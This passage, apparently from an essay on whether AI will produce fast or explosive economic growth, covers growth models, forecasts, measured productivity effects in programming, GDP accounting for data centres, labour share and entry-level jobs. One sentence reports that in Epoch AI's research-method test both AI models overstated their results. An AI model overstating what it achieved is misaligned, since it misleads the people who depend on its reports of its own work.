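Much historical evidence supports this model. Computers have 100 million times as many transistors as in the early 1970s, but people's productivity has grown far less. In Jones's figures, computing's share of American output has stayed between about 3% and 4.5% since the mid-1980s, because prices fell about as fast as use grew. He calculates that infinite free software would make the country only 2% richer, since software is 2% of GDP. Farming shows the same pattern on a larger scale. It employed 43% of American workers in 1860 and 1.2% in 2015, according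 to the White House. Once food was cheap, further improvements in farming added little to total output.

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how automation had worked in the past. They found that machines improve at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. Automation raises productivity by moving tasks from people to these faster-improving machines. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in American total factor productivity (TFP) up to 2023 would have disappeared. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

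They then ran the model forward, letting AI automate research as well as production. If AI continues the pattern of the whole private economy, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If every industry starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but incomes don't become infinite until about 2060. (Infinite income is a property of the equations, of course. It means that growth speeds up until something outside the model stops it.)

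Critics mostly attack the list of tasks. The blogger Bayesian Investor objects in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that the model assumes a fixed set of tasks that production will always need, and that it automates them too late. He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, when Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13%. The objection has some merit. Online shops removed the need for a till instead of making cashiers faster, and a sufficiently capable AI might likewise redesign production to avoid the tasks people are slow at. But some bottlenecks are deliberate. However capable AI becomes, a patient may still want a human doctor to answer for an operation, and a town may still insist on a public hearing before anyone builds a power station.

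### Model three: AI that does the research

Explosive growth needs a loop in which output feeds back into faster growth. Economists have described two of them.

In the research loop, technology A improves at a rate that depends on research effort R and on how hard new ideas are to find:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way. A positive β means that each improvement makes the next one harder. With human researchers, R can grow only as fast as the supply of trained people, which keeps growth steady. But if A is the efficiency of AI and AI does all the research, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Growth then speeds up if λ/β, the return to research, is above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that, under this condition, doubling cumulative research effort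 more than doubles efficiency, which provides more than enough research effort for the next doubling.

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes twelve months. With a return of 2, the next takes eight and a half months and the one after that six, and at that pace efficiency would become infinite in less than three and a half years. With a return of 0.5, the loop still exists, but each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the second takes two years and the third takes four.

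The evidence on returns is mixed. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues estimated β for several fields in 2020. If λ is 1, their figures imply a return of about 5 for computer chips and about a third for the American economy as a whole. So AI research could plausibly speed itself up while research in other areas, such as concrete, crops and kidneys, does not. The loop also needs AI to do all of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds that if people still have to do part of it, they become the limiting factor and growth slows.

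The other loop runs through capital. If machines can do all work, including building more machines, output is proportional to the stock of machines, and the economy grows at this rate:

growth = share of output invested × yearly output per unit of capital − depreciation

If an economy invests a quarter of its output, produces 0.3 units of output a year per unit of capital, and loses 5% of its capital to depreciation each year, it grows 2.5% a year. To grow 30% with the same investment rate, it would have to produce 1.4 units of output a year per unit of capital. A factory, together with its robots and power supply, would then have to produce its own value in under nine months, compared with more than three years at the starting rate. If the economy invested half its output, the factory could take about seventeen months and growth would still reach 30%. This is a more useful test of explosive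 growth than any benchmark for language models, because it measures how fast robots, chip plants and power stations can reproduce themselves.

Energy is the hardest part to reconcile with explosive growth. The Government of Canada expects the country will need to double its electricity infrastructure by 2050, which is growth of about 3% a year. If the economy grew by 30% a year while the grid grew at that rate, electricity use per unit of output would have to fall by about a fifth every year. Advocates of explosive growth reply that superintelligent engineers would find better ways to generate power and build the plants quickly. Even if they did, permits, land and copper would also have to become available as quickly.

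Economists disagree about whether a few persistent bottlenecks would prevent explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts the work of Jones and Tonetti with a 2026 model by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, in which progress in one field spills over into others. In that model, growth can explode despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough, even if full automation doesn't happen all at once.

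The three models ask very different things of the world:

| | Tasks times savings | Bottlenecks | Explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution between tasks | Matters little while savings are small | Low, so work left to people limits output | People aren't necessary for anything essential, or soon won't be |
| Capital | Firms buy the equipment AI needs | More machines can't make up for missing human work | Machines build more machines, within months |
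| Energy | Cheap enough not to eat up the saving | Can itself be the bottleneck | Grows almost as fast as output, or AI cuts the need for it |
| Research | AI doesn't speed it up | AI speeds it up slowly | Returns above 1, or fast-growing capital to make up for lower ones |
| Adoption | The assumed share of tasks within ten years | Decides whether gains take ten years or fifty | Rapid in factories, mines and power plants as well as offices |

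### What forecasters expect

Published estimates fall in all three columns. The University of Pennsylvania's Penn Wharton Budget Model, which uses a method close to Acemoglu's, estimated in 2025 that AI would raise American GDP by 1.5% over ten years. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, led by Iñaki Aldasoro, had put the ten-year gain at 20 to 45%, because they assumed that AI would affect every industry to some degree.

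Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, give the widest range within one study. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and GDP grows by 15% a year. They present the scenarios as illustrations of a framework, not as predictions. Even 15% growth in 2030 could come from a quick one-time rise in the level of GDP rather than a lasting increase in its growth rate.

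| Estimate | Published result | Extra growth a year, over a 2% trend |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | GDP 0.9–1.6% higher after ten years | 0.1–0.2 points |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | GDP 1.5% higher after ten years | 0.15 points |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | GDP 7% higher after ten years | 0.7 points |
| PwC, 2025 | GDP 1–15% higher after ten years | 0.1–1.4 points |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, 2024 | GDP 20–45% higher after ten years | 1.8–3.8 points |
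| Jones and Tonetti, past pattern | Growth of 2.5% by 2075 | 0.5 points |
| Jones and colleagues, extreme | Growth of 15% by 2030 | 13 points |
| Bayesian Investor | Growth of at least 30% by 2040 | 28 points or more |
| Hanson, 2001 | Growth of 45% with full automation | 43 points |

In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thought economic growth of 30% a year was possible by the end of this decade, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). Official forecasters expect far less. The US Congressional Budget Office assumed in early 2026 that AI would add about a tenth of a percentage point a year to productivity growth.

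Most economists' forecasts are closer to the budget office's. In a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2026, the median economist expected long-run American growth of about 2.5% a year, and only about 3.5% if AI progressed rapidly. Respondents disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would arrive. This fits the argument in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) that most of the gap between the two groups comes from the weight economists give to bottlenecks.

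New evidence about AI capability won't settle much of this disagreement by itself. An economist who assumes a low σ can watch AI prove theorems and still expect 2.5% growth, because she never thought theorems were what held growth back, while an optimist sees the same theorems as the start of the research loop. Both would change their views in response to evidence about the tasks around the AI, such as how long a drug takes to get from a promising molecule to a pharmacy once the molecule costs nothing to find.

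The estimates differ partly because they cover different countries and periods, and because some measure GDP while others measure TFP. The older ones are also about tools that nobody uses any more. The White House economists confuse spending with productivity when they suggest that AI investment in early 2025 seems to rule out the lowest estimates. Those estimates are about productivity, so Acemoglu could be right even during a construction boom.

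### What a government has to assume

At Acemoglu's rate of cost savings, the task model implies that AI would have to cut costs on about 21% of all work in Canada to produce the claimed 3% gain by 2031. At the higher rate in the updated calculation, 11% would be enough, and less if firms also invest more. If adoption rises in a straight line from today's 12% of firms to the target of 60% in 2034, about 42% would be using AI in 2031. If those firms are of average size, AI would have to affect between a quarter and a half of all their work, which is demanding for five years but not absurd.

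In the bottleneck model, if displaced workers stay idle, the same 3% requires AI to make 3% of the country's work completely free when σ is 0.5, or 11% when σ is 0.2. Neither this claim nor the British, Indian and Emirati ones need explosive growth.

If Trump meant the kind of change that multiplied Britain's growth rate by five, his claim implies raising growth from 2% a year to 10%. After ten years, the economy would be 2.1 times as large as it would have been at 2%. If production needs tasks in fixed proportions, AI would have to take over 53% of all work in that decade, at no cost, and every displaced worker would have to move to useful work in the other 47%. To sustain 10% growth after that, AI would have to keep removing bottlenecks at the same pace or set off one of the feedback loops. If Trump meant only that AI will have a larger economic effect than the computer, a permanent gain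 of about 15% would be enough, and several ordinary estimates reach that.

Governments are fairly open that AI's benefits depend on adoption. The Government of Canada writes that its strategy "asserts that adoption will drive AI's benefits", and it identifies low literacy and low trust as the binding constraints. It ranks the country 44th of 47 for AI training and acknowledges that power for large data centres is currently limited. British ministers qualified their 1.5-point estimate with "if fully embraced", and America's Action Plan treats the electricity grid as an obstacle.

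These governments say much less about substitution, except in the White House chapter, which includes a caveat about partial replacement. Canada promises that AI will help workers move into "higher-value roles", but its GDP figure doesn't come with an estimate of how many will do so. In the bottleneck model, that move accounts for the difference between the two columns of gains. The Kyoto Vision's signatories welcomed faster science, but it leads to a lasting increase in the growth rate only if discoveries don't become harder to make just as quickly. None of these governments has published an assumption about whether they will.

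## Compare the claim with measured effects

The measured effects of AI get smaller at each step from individual tasks to the national economy. Programmers write many times as much code with AI but release only somewhat more software, and American productivity is growing at about its long-run average. Programming has the best data because developers' tools record nearly everything they do.

### A company that set out to double its output

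In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output by the number of pull requests (packages of proposed code changes) that each engineer got accepted per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from submitting 21 pull requests a month to 44.

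It is harder to say how much of this increase AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it and how heavily. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting with that of colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. By this method, AI raised output by about 46%. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, when new models, automatic code reviewers and the approaching deadline coincided. AI therefore multiplied the company's output by between 1.5 and slightly over 2. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14 to 18%, and neither result was statistically significant by the usual standard. However, both methods exclude any contribution AI made to the shared rise.

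The median pull request nearly doubled in size, so engineers did not meet the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the gain was slow and uneven. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and grew further as they used it more. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while the lightest gained nothing. In code that the company had started before 2022, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

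The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the company handed much of the code review to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with written comments from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Engineers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, which is reassuring, but a security hole can go unnoticed for years. As He and colleagues point out, the company had unlimited AI budgets and plenty of new code, so its results are closer to an upper bound than to an average.

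### From code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed developers' work closer to the point where it reaches customers. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Their estimates cover three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

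| Stage of the work | Output with all three kinds of tool (1 = without AI) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The 180% rise in commits and the 30% rise in releases are both accurate figures, so a defender of a growth claim could quote the first and a sceptic the second. Releases are closer to what GDP measures, because commits are not sold.

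Even the number of releases may overstate the gains. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't. More of them fail to find even a modest audience. The data can't show whether the additional apps are poor or customers need time to discover them. The study also leaves out software that firms write for their own use, such as a bank's payment system, where the gains could be larger or smaller.

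A rough calculation scales these results to the whole economy. Software is about 2% of American GDP, according to Charles Jones. If every developer produced 30% more software and the extra was as valuable as the rest, GDP would see a one-time rise of 0.6%, a respectable contribution from one small industry. A lasting increase in growth would need a new gain of that size every year, or similar gains in much larger industries such as health care.

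Both data sets end in the first half of 2026, so they miss the newest models, which can handle longer jobs with less supervision.

### Other occupations

Trials outside programming are fewer and mostly older. Demirer and colleagues note that most earlier studies, across occupations from law to customer support, found gains of 15 to 50% on particular tasks, usually with chatbots or autocomplete. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest early trials with programmers, in which AI increased the number of tasks completed by 26% among 4,867 developers at three companies. But in early 2025 the research group METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI on software they knew well, though they believed it had made them faster. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many programmers refused to do tasks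 without AI. This suggests that they find the tools useful, but it will also make controlled experiments harder to run.

A more recent trial measured job offers and retention, which are closer to a final result. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 job applicants, mostly for customer-service work in the Philippines, to interviews with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. People made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer and 17% more likely to be in the job a month later. The employers evidently learned more from the AI's interviews. But if they had a fixed number of posts to fill, some of those offers came at the expense of other applicants, and the percentages overstate the rise in total output.

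An older trial suggests that saving workers time may not raise output. Researchers gave randomly chosen office workers at 66 firms an AI assistant for email, meetings and documents. Those who used it spent about two hours less a week on email, but the researchers found no change in the amount or kind of work they did. The workers used some of the saved time to work less in the evenings, a benefit that GDP doesn't count.

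### What firms report

Surveys of firms give very different adoption rates. The US Census Bureau found that about 10% of firms used AI in September 2025, but in a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which Ivan Yotzov and colleagues published in February 2026, about 70% said their firms used it. The Census Bureau's survey counts small and large firms equally, and it asked a narrower question. Surveys of workers give rates in between. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) puts the share of American workers who used generative AI in August 2025 at 37%.

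The executives' answers about how much they used AI are more useful. They used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubled a person's output in those hours and had no effect on the rest of a 40-hour week, it would raise that person's total output by just under 4%. More than 80% of the firms reported that AI had no effect on their productivity or employment over the previous three years.

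The same executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year. That is close to what Canada's 3% of GDP requires and far below anything resembling an industrial revolution. But executives can misjudge productivity gains. In another 2026 survey, American executives reported larger gains than their firms' revenues showed.

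### Theorems, medicines and GDP

In Manila, Trump also said that AI was solving in minutes problems that had been open for forty years. Some had been open for longer. In November 2026, mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed that dates from 1859. The claim of "minutes" is harder to defend. That same month, a research system at the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers, and it found the proof on the third day of its run, according to The Quantum Insider. Human experts then had to work through the result.

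A proof in three days is still astonishing, and the difference between minutes and days hardly matters for the economy. The economic effect depends on what follows the proof. Mathematicians had assumed for generations that the Riemann hypothesis was true and had checked it for trillions of cases, so no company was waiting for the proof before it could build something.

A recent algorithm is a landmark in theory, but it will not make any data centre cheaper to run. In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a proof, first found by an Anthropic model, that computers can solve 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, faster than theorists had believed possible. For a list of n numbers, the running time falls from about n² steps to about n^1.9992. With a billion numbers, the new method saves at most 1.7% of the steps, and its overhead probably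 outweighs that saving.

Medicine has a clearer path to output, but a long one. In November OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 models can design new proteins, and about 11% of the designs attached to their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News. A protein that attaches to its target is the start of a drug. Chemists then have to turn it into something the body tolerates, and doctors have to test it on people, usually in three rounds. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, and the process commonly takes a decade. AI may improve the odds and shorten the design work, but a trial that requires two years of follow-up will still take at least two years.

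Once a factory produces the drug and hospitals buy it, the sales count towards GDP, but the years of life that patients gain don't. American statisticians also value most research by what it costs, so if AI makes the same discovery for a tenth of the price, recorded investment in research could fall. AI's scientific results are therefore strong evidence of what the systems can do but weak evidence of current growth. For the same reasons, flat GDP is weak evidence that the science is worthless.

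### Does AI speed up AI research?

Research on AI itself could take effect much faster, because a better training method can go into the next model within months. It also drives one of the two loops that could produce explosive growth.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed an unusually strong new model to more computing power and investment.

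In an interview published a few weeks later, on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. Both statements can be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI's help may be keeping progress steady. AI would then be valuable to the lab without producing the acceleration that explosive growth needs. The situation may also have changed during the autumn. The index is better evidence than an interview with an executive whose company sells AI models, but it is older.

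Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether AI can invent new methods, which code counts don't measure. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Epoch reported in October that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task. So by the autumn of 2026, AI was writing much of the code in AI research but doing less of the work of developing new ideas.

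### Growth of 4.3%

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from a first estimate of 3.4%, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). Official statisticians raised the figure mainly because businesses had invested more in AI and software, and consumers had spent more, than first estimated. They will publish another estimate on 23 December. Trump called for an investigation into the revision and alleged that it was deliberate, according to *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised* (EconoTimes, 2026).

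An annual rate shows how much the economy would grow if it kept up the quarter's pace for a full year. The economy had grown more slowly in the three quarters before, at annual rates of 0.2%, 2.5% and 2.2%, according to Brown and the Bureau of Economic Analysis's list of releases (BEA (2026)). Over all four quarters it grew about 2.3%, which is good but ordinary growth for a year.

Output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That figure may be revised up because it came before the GDP revision. In manufacturing, output per hour rose by only 0.3%. Quarterly productivity jumps around a lot, so the change over a full year is more informative. Productivity rose 2.1% over the year, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That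 is at the low end of the range for the past two years, close to the average since 1947, and about 0.6 points above the average for 2007 to 2019. The improvement on 2007 to 2019 is large enough to include an AI effect of the size that most governments claim, but nobody has shown that AI caused it.

### Why a data centre raises GDP before anyone uses it

Suppose a company builds a $100 million data centre in a country that produces $1,000 million a year. It spends $70 million on imported chips and $30 million on local builders, cables and concrete. Statisticians add the $100 million to investment and subtract the $70 million of imports, so GDP rises by $30 million, or 3%.

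| Year | What happens | GDP ($ million) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No data centres | 1,000 | |
| 1 | The company builds one | 1,030 | 3.0% |
| 2 | It builds another of the same size | 1,030 | 0% |
| 3 | It stops building, and both stand idle | 1,000 | −2.9% |
| 3, with useful AI | It stops building, and the two centres let customers produce $40 million more | 1,040 | 1.0% |

Growth in the first year would be 3% even if the chips were never used. In the second year, the same spending adds nothing to growth, because construction spending adds to growth only when it rises. Only growth in the third year shows whether the data centres were worth building. American data-centre spending is still rising, so the country is still in the building phase covered by the first two rows, and we can't yet tell from its growth figures whether the investment is a good one.

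Subtracting imports only cancels chips that statisticians have already counted as investment. If the company in the example had never bought them, both entries would disappear and GDP would be the same. People often misread this subtraction. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, for example, reported in November that AI investment was holding back American growth because equipment imports had taken about 1.5 points off it.

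Because of imports, the AI boom adds much less to economic growth than the investment figures suggest. Investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, according to *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026), but trade took 3.21 percentage points off growth in the same quarter, according to *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3%* (牛, 2026). The effect of imports is likely to last because firms benefit from better chips only by buying each new generation, as Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026) explain in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*.

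Estimates of AI's share of growth depend heavily on what economists include and whether they subtract imports. Knightley's *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (2026) applies several definitions to the same data. *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (Axios, 2026) reports a first-quarter estimate by Federal Reserve economists. Economist Menzie Chinn compared AI investment with AI imports for the third quarter in *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026).

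| Period | What the estimate includes | Imports subtracted? | Share of US growth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Technology equipment and software | No | 92% | Jason Furman, in Knightley |
| First quarter of 2026 | Software, data centres, power and computers | Yes | About 35% | Axios |
| Year to second quarter of 2026 | All information equipment, software and data centres | No | 50% | Knightley |
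| Year to second quarter of 2026 | Computers and software | Yes | 36% | Knightley |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Computers and software, without buildings | Yes | About zero | Econbrowser |

A third is a fair estimate for the past year. The 92% figure is arithmetically correct, but it doesn't account for imports and comes from a half-year in which the rest of the economy barely grew.

Even a third may be too much, because the example assumed that the builders had nothing else to do. Baker (2026) argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that AI is taking workers and materials from other projects. Construction of other business buildings has fallen since the start of 2025, and employers in several regions can't find builders. If a crew wires a data centre instead of a hospital, the whole job counts as AI's contribution to GDP, although GDP hasn't changed. The Minneapolis Fed's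 *How is AI influencing interest rates, investment, productivity, prices, and more* supports his argument with evidence that total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, despite the AI boom. High interest rates, however, explain part of the weakness in other investment.

These estimates, however, leave out spending by people whose shares have risen, which Knightley puts at about 0.44% of GDP. This spending is a real effect of AI on demand, but it depends on investors' expectations and could reverse if the stock market falls.

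### A delay or a lasting limit

There are two serious explanations for why large gains on tasks haven't produced a visible gain in national productivity.

One explanation is that AI needs time to raise productivity, as electric motors and computers did. The economist Robert Solow complained in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. From the mid-1990s, American productivity grew by nearly 3% a year for about a decade. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson attribute part of such delays to reorganisation. While a firm retrains staff and redesigns its processes, statisticians count the hours spent but record no output from them, so productivity looks worse than it is. The software company fits this account on a small scale, since most of its gain came months after its developers first used AI.

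The other explanation is that bottlenecks will persist. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage of software production, so more code is a poor substitute for more people to review and launch it. Nobody knows whether that value holds outside software, but if it held for the whole economy, making half of all work free would raise output by only 26% if the displaced people stayed idle, or to 2.5 times its current level if they all moved to the remaining work.

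Their results on successive tools partly support both sides. Autocomplete raised releases by 10%, and adding agents brought the gain to 30%, so better AI does lead to more finished software. But the gain in commits grew faster, from about 40% to 180%, so a smaller share of the extra work was released. The company that doubled its output got around its shortage of reviewers by letting AI approve code. If many faults turn up later, that change will have removed a safeguard rather than a bottleneck.

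Some data would favour one explanation over the other:

| What to watch | If the gains are only delayed | If bottlenecks last |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity in finance, information and professional services, compared with construction, transport and hospitality | The gap widens year after year | The gap stays about the same |
| Firms that use AI heavily, compared with similar firms that don't | They keep pulling ahead | They pull ahead, then level off |
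| Software releases and app use, compared with code written | They start to catch up | They fall further behind |
| Pay for work that AI can't do, such as final review or electrical wiring | Rises roughly in line with other pay | Rises faster, because that work is scarce |
| Total factor productivity (TFP) | Speeds up, even after the building boom ends | Stays near its old rate |

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve, makes the comparison described in the first row. It finds that productivity has grown faster in industries more exposed to AI, but this was also true before, and the gap hadn't clearly widened by mid-2026. The paper describes the economy as in a "buildout phase". Even a wider gap wouldn't prove that AI was the cause, because these industries differ in many other ways.

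For now, a steady gap also fits both explanations, because so many firms use AI only lightly. The comparison will be much more informative once people in the exposed industries use AI for ten or twenty hours a week instead of one or two. If the gap still hasn't widened a few years after that, it will be hard to argue that delay is the reason.

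## Ask who receives the gains

An economy can grow as its government predicted while workers, and even the country as a whole, lose income. The table shows an invented country before and after its firms buy AI systems that do much of their office work. The firms produce more with fewer people, and the laid-off office workers compete for the remaining jobs, which lowers pay.

| $ million a year | Before | After | Change |
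|---|---|---|---|
| Output (GDP) | 1,000 | 1,100 | +10% |
| Wages and benefits | 600 | 580 | −3% |
| Profits | 400 | 520 | +30% |
| Profits that go to owners abroad | 100 | 250 | +150% |
| Income that stays in the country | 900 | 850 | −6% |

Total pay falls here because the labour share drops from 60% to 53%. Anything below 54.5% would have been enough.

The last two rows matter to countries that host foreign-owned factories and data centres, because GDP includes the profits that go to the foreign owners. In Ireland, where American technology and drug companies record huge profits, statisticians also publish a measure of national income that excludes most of those profits and comes to less than 60% of GDP.

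### What automation does to pay

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who built the standard model of automation and wages, describe how automation can both hurt and help workers. When a machine takes over a task, the income from that task moves from workers to the machine's owner. But the task also becomes cheaper, so customers have money left over and firms expand, which raises demand for the work people still do. New kinds of work can also push workers' share of income back up.

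Mediocre machines are therefore the worst for workers. If a phone menu costs 5% less than a receptionist, she loses her whole wage but the firm saves only 5% of it, which is too little to create much work for anyone else.

In the bottleneck model, the tasks that hold back growth also protect workers' pay. Tasks that AI makes cheap take up a shrinking part of total spending, so people who do the remaining tasks can charge more. If AI can do everything, that protection disappears, because no employer will pay a person more than it costs to run a machine that does the same job. A government that promises explosive growth should therefore expect labour's share of income to collapse, and needs a plan for how people without shares in AI companies will live.

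### Less than half

American workers received 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is the total of wages, profits and other income from production, and in theory it equals GDP. Workers are on track to receive less than half of this income in 2026 as a whole, for the first time since records began in 1929.

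The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) reports another official measure of labor's share. It covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. Because the two measures are defined differently, the three-point gap between them isn't a three-point fall in labor's share over three months.

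Workers' pay doesn't have to fall when their share does, as International Business Times points out, but a small drop in share can cancel their gains from a year's growth. If the economy grows by 2.3% in a year, as America's did over the past four quarters, a drop from 50.7% to 49.6% leaves workers' total pay about the same.

AI can't explain most of the long decline in workers' share of income. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that the Bureau's measure was 63.9% in early 2000, and *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that it has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. So about seven of the eleven lost points were lost more than a decade before ChatGPT was released. Economists usually blame earlier technology, the rise of a few very profitable firms in each industry, and workers' weaker bargaining position.

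New York Fed economists found in Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) that the fall in labour's share of income since the pandemic followed the pattern of earlier recoveries. It happened within industries, so it did not come from a shift towards businesses that employ few people. They saw little reason to expect anything new, but they published in June, and the Bureau's next figure was 0.9 points lower. In November the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr called the past year's decline particularly steep, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). He said that changes in how statisticians assign income to labour and capital explain part of the fall, though a downward trend remains after adjusting for them.

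AI may well have contributed to that last drop, even without replacing anyone. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that data centres use vast amounts of capital but employ very few people, so when they crowd out factories and housing, demand for workers falls. He expects this to slow wage growth rather than cause mass unemployment. *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that corporate earnings grew by 23% in a year when GDP, before adjusting for inflation, grew by only 6%, which fits his argument. However, those earnings come from all industries, and nobody has separated out AI's part.

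Workers get some of the profit back through shares they own, but not much. According to the Federal Reserve survey that Barr cited, the wealthiest tenth of households hold nearly three quarters of American wealth and the bottom half about 2%. The households in between own only 17% of publicly traded stocks.

### Fewer first jobs

The most detailed recent evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed group of American firms up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with.

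They found no general loss of jobs. Employment at these firms had risen by about 6% since November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grown by about 10% in the other three. Their headline figure is that young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. The gap comes mostly from firms hiring fewer beginners, and there is no similar gap among older workers.

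Several findings point to AI as a cause. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, and the gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms. They also argue in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that higher interest rates do not explain well why entry-level hiring in particular fell. But the gap shrinks once they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller effect. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that their estimates adjusted for firms' overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation. AI is probably part of the cause, but the 19% is not the share of young people's jobs that AI has taken.

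The IMF reported a similar result in January 2026. After five years, employment in vulnerable occupations was 3.6% lower in regions with the highest demand for AI skills than in regions with less demand.

Beginners are also the people AI helps most once they have a job. *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026) cites an experiment in which professionals finished writing assignments 40% faster with AI and did them 18% better, and the weakest writers improved most. Barr hopes that AI will spread expertise that used to take years to acquire. It might, but employers can also respond to better beginners by hiring fewer of them, and so far the payroll data fit that outcome better.

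These results make official job promises harder to interpret. A job that a firm never advertises doesn't appear in counts of layoffs or of new "AI-related" jobs. Canada could therefore reach its promised 250,000 jobs while its graduates find it harder to start a career. The employment rate of people in their early twenties would be a better test, but ministers haven't set a target for it.

### A few companies

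AI's profits also depend on how many firms compete at each stage of production, and at most stages there are few.

| Market | Leading firms | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | ASML | All |
| Contract chip-making | TSMC | About 70% of revenue |
| AI chips | Nvidia | Over 60% of computing power |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Just over 60% of spending |
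| Language models sold to businesses | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Nearly 90% of spending |

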